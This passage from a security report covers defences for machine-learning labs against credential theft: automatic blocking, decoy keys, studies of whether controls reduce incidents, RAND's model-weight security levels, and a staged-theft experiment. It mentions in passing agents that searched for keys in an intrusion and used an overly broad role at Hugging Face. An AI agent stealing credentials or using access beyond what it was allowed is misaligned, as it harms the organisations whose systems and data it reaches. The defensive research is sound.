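Falco detected the scripted attacks in about a second, which would be early enough to interrupt an 86-second theft. But it mainly raises alerts, and a person may need minutes or hours to act on one. Automatic blocking removes that delay by stopping an action or process as soon as a rule matches.

*eBPF-PATROL* (2025) presents a blocking tool that stopped every attack its developers tried, including a container escape and attempts to read sensitive files. It also blocked a harmless diagnostic script that used a debugging function, until the developers changed the rule. They acknowledge that the tool raised no other false alarms because of how they had designed the rules. Their test workloads were mostly web servers, databases and stress tests, which behave more predictably than notebooks.

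Blocking doesn't have to slow programs down much. *GoLeash* (2025) describes a tool that limits what malicious packages can do in Go programs. The tool added 2.1% to the processor time for each request on the Kubernetes API server. Most machine-learning code is in Python, so a laboratory couldn't use this tool for its training jobs.

Wrongly stopping a job can be far more wasteful. In the invented laboratory, automatic blocking on the first signal alone would stop ten harmless jobs a day. If each job used eight GPUs and lost an hour of work since its last checkpoint, the laboratory would waste 80 GPU-hours a day. Researchers would soon ask for exemptions, which an attacker could exploit.

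The laboratory could contain a theft without ending the job by cutting the pod's outside connections, suspending its cloud identity or, as Kaspersky suggests, temporarily limiting the number of requests it can make. A job that needs only local data could continue while someone investigates. Keeping the pod running also preserves its memory and files, which deleting it would destroy. Full blocking makes more sense for actions that a research job almost never needs, such as mounting the node's disk.

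### Decoy credentials

A laboratory can also detect stolen credentials by planting decoys, as security companies do to study thieves. It could put a decoy key in an environment file beside the researcher's real keys and receive an alert when anyone tries to use the decoy. This avoids many false alarms, because the monitor doesn't have to distinguish a thief's use of a key from the researcher's.

An alert can also come earlier, when a process opens the file. *Koney* (2025) describes a system that places decoy tokens in Kubernetes pods and uses Tetragon to monitor them. When a process opens a decoy, Tetragon notifies Koney, which identifies the decoy and logs the incident. This could reveal a malicious package before it sends anything out, but a backup program or a researcher searching through her files would set off the same alert.

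Suppose, again with invented numbers, that harmless software opens the decoy five times in 100 days and a malicious package opens it 60% of the time. The laboratory would get about eight false alarms for each true one, somewhat fewer than with the two-signal rule, but would miss 40% of attacks. Alerting only when someone tries to use the decoy would remove most of the false alarms, but the warning would come later.

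Decoy keys work best against intruders who search widely, as the agents in the July intrusion did. An intruder who tries every key will always find the decoy, but one who tries a single key at random has only a 20% chance of choosing the decoy from among four real keys. More decoys would raise that chance, but researchers might confuse them with real keys. A package that steals only the variable containing the tracker key would avoid all the decoys.

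## How the effect of these defences has been measured

Testing whether a defence works requires comparing environments that have it with similar ones that don't. If a laboratory installs a secret manager and loses no keys the next year, perhaps nobody tried to steal any. A defence can reduce the number of compromises, limit the damage each one does or help staff contain it faster. Short-lived credentials, for instance, don't keep a malicious package out of a pod, so a laboratory that counted only compromises would see no benefit from them.

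### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scans | Working keys or open servers exist, and roughly how many | Cover only what is public |
| Honeypots | How fast attackers act and what they try | Attract attackers who search widely, not those who target one laboratory |
| Incident reports | How a particular attack succeeded | Omit attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed |
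| Laboratory tests | Whether a control stops a chosen attack | The testers, often the product's developers, choose the attacks |
| Comparisons across organisations | Whether organisations with a control have fewer or smaller losses | These organisations differ in other ways too |

Researchers could design scans and honeypots to measure a defence's effect. For example, a team could leak one-hour tokens in half of its decoy repositories and long-lived keys in the other half, then compare what thieves managed to do with each. The honeypot studies described earlier mostly measured attackers' speed instead.

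Incident reports are useful for understanding why controls fail, but they contain little evidence of how often controls succeed. For example, Hugging Face's account describes what agents did with an overly broad role, but nobody publishes accounts of intruders who gave up because a role was narrow.

A high score in a laboratory test can mean little in practice. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) discusses a test of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. Researchers invented four company networks and picked 200 known software flaws at random. Of these, 137 could have affected the networks, and the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of them. But the researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, and attackers don't choose flaws at random. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited. The same caution applies to KubeFence's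 perfect score, because its developers chose the 15 dangerous settings.

Vendors' tests have a further problem, which is that a company has little reason to publish a test its own product failed.

### Comparisons across organisations

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that link security controls to real incidents or losses. The strongest predictors were the attack surface (the parts of a system an attacker can reach) and how quickly security updates were installed. None of the studies was a randomised trial. Woods and Seymour have both worked for Coalition, a cyber-insurance company whose claims report is among the 18.

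The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has twice compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims, in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* and *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used a compulsory survey by Israel's statistics office. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared each organisation with its own past.

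| Study | Sample | Outcome | Reported effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan, first study | Clients that answered the questionnaire | A claim, or notice of a possible one, from November 2020 to November 2021 | 5.58 times as likely without automated hardening | Considers each control alone |
| Marsh, 2025 | Thousands of organisations | A material cyber event | 13% less likely with regular response exercises | Careful organisations may run more exercises |
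| Gandal and colleagues | 993 firms | Having to handle an attack in the past year | From 80% to 42% with six basic controls, for the riskiest firms | Firms reported their own incidents, including failed attacks |
| *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* | 15 organisations | Incidents and speed of handling | Fewer incidents, handled faster | Each organisation's only comparison is its own past |

The hardening figure refers to software that enforces approved settings and restores them if they change. Its apparently very strong effect is uncertain because 96% of the organisations already had such software. In a sample of 1,000, only 40 would lack it. If two of those made a claim, one fewer claim would halve the ratio.

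Other results in the same study suggest that the controls only partly explain the lower claim rates. Organisations that aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week had less than half the claim rate of those that didn't (a ratio of 2.19). For critical flaws, which are more dangerous, the ratio was only 1.57. Only 24% of organisations met the first target, so they may have been unusually well run. Requiring a second login factor for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally means that it made claims more likely, but Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect.

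The 2025 effects look smaller than those in the earlier study. Each 25-percentage-point rise in the share of computers with endpoint detection, which watches individual machines for attacks, was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If this compounds, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower the chance by about 34% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The earlier study's ratio of 2.23 for a similar control implies a 55% reduction. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that how fully and how well an organisation uses a control now matters more than whether it has one.

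Attacks also lead organisations to buy security products, which can make a useful control look harmful. In *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) matched 102 US organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 that reported none. They counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detection and recovery, each organisation's products covered. In 2018 the two groups averaged 1.54 and 1.51 functions. By 2022 the average had risen to 2.42 in the attacked group and 1.93 in the other. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures might conclude that security products attract attackers.

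Gandal and colleagues had the same problem, because firms with more controls reported more incidents in their raw data. To correct for this, they compared firms that had fully followed a 2017 government directive with firms that knew of it but hadn't. The first group had 1.1 more controls on average (15.8 against 14.7), and 42% of them had to handle an attack, compared with 49% of the second group. In its simplest form, the method divides the 7-point difference by the 1.1 extra controls, which gives a reduction of about 6 percentage points per control. The full analysis also adjusts for firm size, industry and use of cloud services.

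This method attributes the whole difference to the counted controls. Firms that follow a 140-page directive may also be careful in ways the survey didn't cover, in which case the result overstates the controls' effect. The researchers draw no conclusions about individual controls.

Neither these studies nor the result categories in Woods and Seymour's review isolate machine-learning environments, secret managers or Kubernetes controls. Researchers can scan a company's web servers from outside, but they need its cooperation to learn how its pods get their keys. The nearest result is Marsh McLennan's ratio of 2.92 for managing administrator rights on desktop computers, which is very different from managing a service account in a cluster. Insurance claims also come mostly from other kinds of attack. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*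 reports that attackers got in through remote-access services in 87% of the ransomware claims made to the insurer At-Bay in 2025.

### Why nobody has run a large trial

Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* quotes Woods on two practical obstacles to trials of security controls. Organisations don't want to be in the group that goes without the control. A control also has no standard dose, as an injection does, because its effect depends on who configures and monitors it.

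Serious incidents are also rare. Woods found that about 1,500 of Coalition's 100,000 customers have one each year, or 1.5%. Suppose a control halves that rate to 0.75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about

7.84 × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.9925) ÷ 0.0075² ≈ 3,100

organisations in each group, followed for a year. No research laboratory could arrange this alone.

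Comparing damage is hard too, because a few huge losses can dominate an average. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median annual loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, while the costliest tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

### Tests and judgement behind official recommendations

The best-known official advice on securing clusters is the *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), published by two US government security agencies, NSA and CISA. It cites nine works: configuration standards, Kubernetes documentation, two blog posts, two entries from a catalogue of attack techniques and one government analysis report. None is a study of whether the recommended settings reduce compromises. The guide also encourages administrators to adapt a template for Pod Security Policies, a feature that Kubernetes removed in August 2022,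 the month the current version of the guide was published. According to Kubernetes, that version was still the latest in November 2023.

The usual reference for protecting models has been *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, with a co-author from the security company Irregular. It identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Irregular's summary, which has the same title, describes the benchmarks for these levels as preliminary.

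RAND's successor report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), applied the same approach to research know-how, such as new training techniques. Twenty experts judged whether attackers of each capability could carry out each attack, and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then looked for levels where the defences seemed too weak or too strong. They also interviewed experts and reviewed past cases of theft. The results show what experienced people expect to work, but not whether organisations at one level lose less than those at another.

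*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into draft requirements, with advice from security staff at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The level is meant to withstand state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Such attacks are too rare and secret for anyone to compile statistics on them, so expert judgement may be the only available basis for the requirements. The draft lists uncertainties, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

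| Recommendation | Made by | Best available support |
|---|---|---|
| Install security updates promptly | NSA and CISA | Correlations across many organisations |
| Reject privileged containers | NSA and CISA | Laboratory tests of specific attacks |
| Collect audit logs and raise alerts | NSA and CISA | Laboratory tests, and correlations for monitoring in general |
| Encrypt Kubernetes Secrets | NSA and CISA | Knowledge of how the database stores them |
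| Block network traffic unless a rule allows it | NSA and CISA | Incident reports and expert judgement |
| Divide sensitive knowledge among staff and systems | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Expert judgement and past cases |
| Limit the bandwidth out of systems that hold weights | Thiergart and colleagues | Arithmetic and expert judgement |

No trial is needed to show that the last recommendation would slow a thief down, because a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabit per second. It takes judgement to decide whether attackers could get around the limit and whether researchers could work with it.

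### A study one laboratory could run

A laboratory could stage harmless thefts instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose it has 12 research teams that use long-lived keys and plans to move them all to short-lived credentials. It randomly assigns the teams to four groups of three, and the groups switch one at a time. Testers attack every team in the same way before any group switches and again after each switch.

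| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived |
| B | Long-lived | Long-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived |
| C | Long-lived | Long-lived | Long-lived | Short-lived | Short-lived |
| D | Long-lived | Long-lived | Long-lived | Long-lived | Short-lived |

If the rounds are six weeks apart, the study takes about six months and produces 60 exercises. Every team eventually gets the new credentials. In rounds 2 to 4, the laboratory can compare teams that have switched with teams that haven't, while both face the same software and staff.

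In each exercise, the testers place the same harmless package in one of the team's training pods. The package copies every credential it can read to a protected store. The testers check which systems those credentials open after one minute and again after 24 hours, by which time the job has ended. They are allowed to log in but not to open real data. The security staff know that exercises will happen but not when.

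The main outcome, chosen in advance, would be the number of systems the copied credentials still open after 24 hours. This would test whether tokens expire on time and whether teams still have working old keys, either left in a home directory or kept for a service that doesn't accept short-lived ones. The laboratory would also record how long staff take to notice each exercise and cut off access.

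The number of systems open after one minute is a useful check because expiry alone should hardly change it. If it falls sharply, the teams probably removed unused keys or permissions when they switched to short-lived credentials, and the laboratory shouldn't credit that drop to expiry.

To measure the burden of the change, the laboratory would count the hours engineers spend on it, the hours researchers lose to login problems, the GPU-hours wasted when a credential expires during a job, and the exceptions teams request. It should also record what share of each team's credentials actually became short-lived, since that is the closest measure of how much of the change each team received.

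With only 12 teams, chance could produce a misleading difference. There are 12! ÷ (3!)⁴ = 369,600 ways to divide the teams into the four groups of three. The laboratory can recalculate the result for a large random sample of these divisions. If fewer than 5% give a difference at least as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The main threat to validity is that the exercises change how the teams behave. If testers find a key that opens every project's data, the laboratory can't leave it in place for months to protect the experiment. Teams still waiting to switch may also clean up their keys after hearing what happened to their colleagues. Both effects would make the new credentials look less useful than they are, because the comparison group would be improving too. The laboratory can limit this by withholding routine results until the end and recording every urgent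 repair.

A fixed attack also can't adapt as a real thief would. After the fifth round, the laboratory could let testers try any authorised method against a few teams, to see whether the testers find a way around the new credentials.
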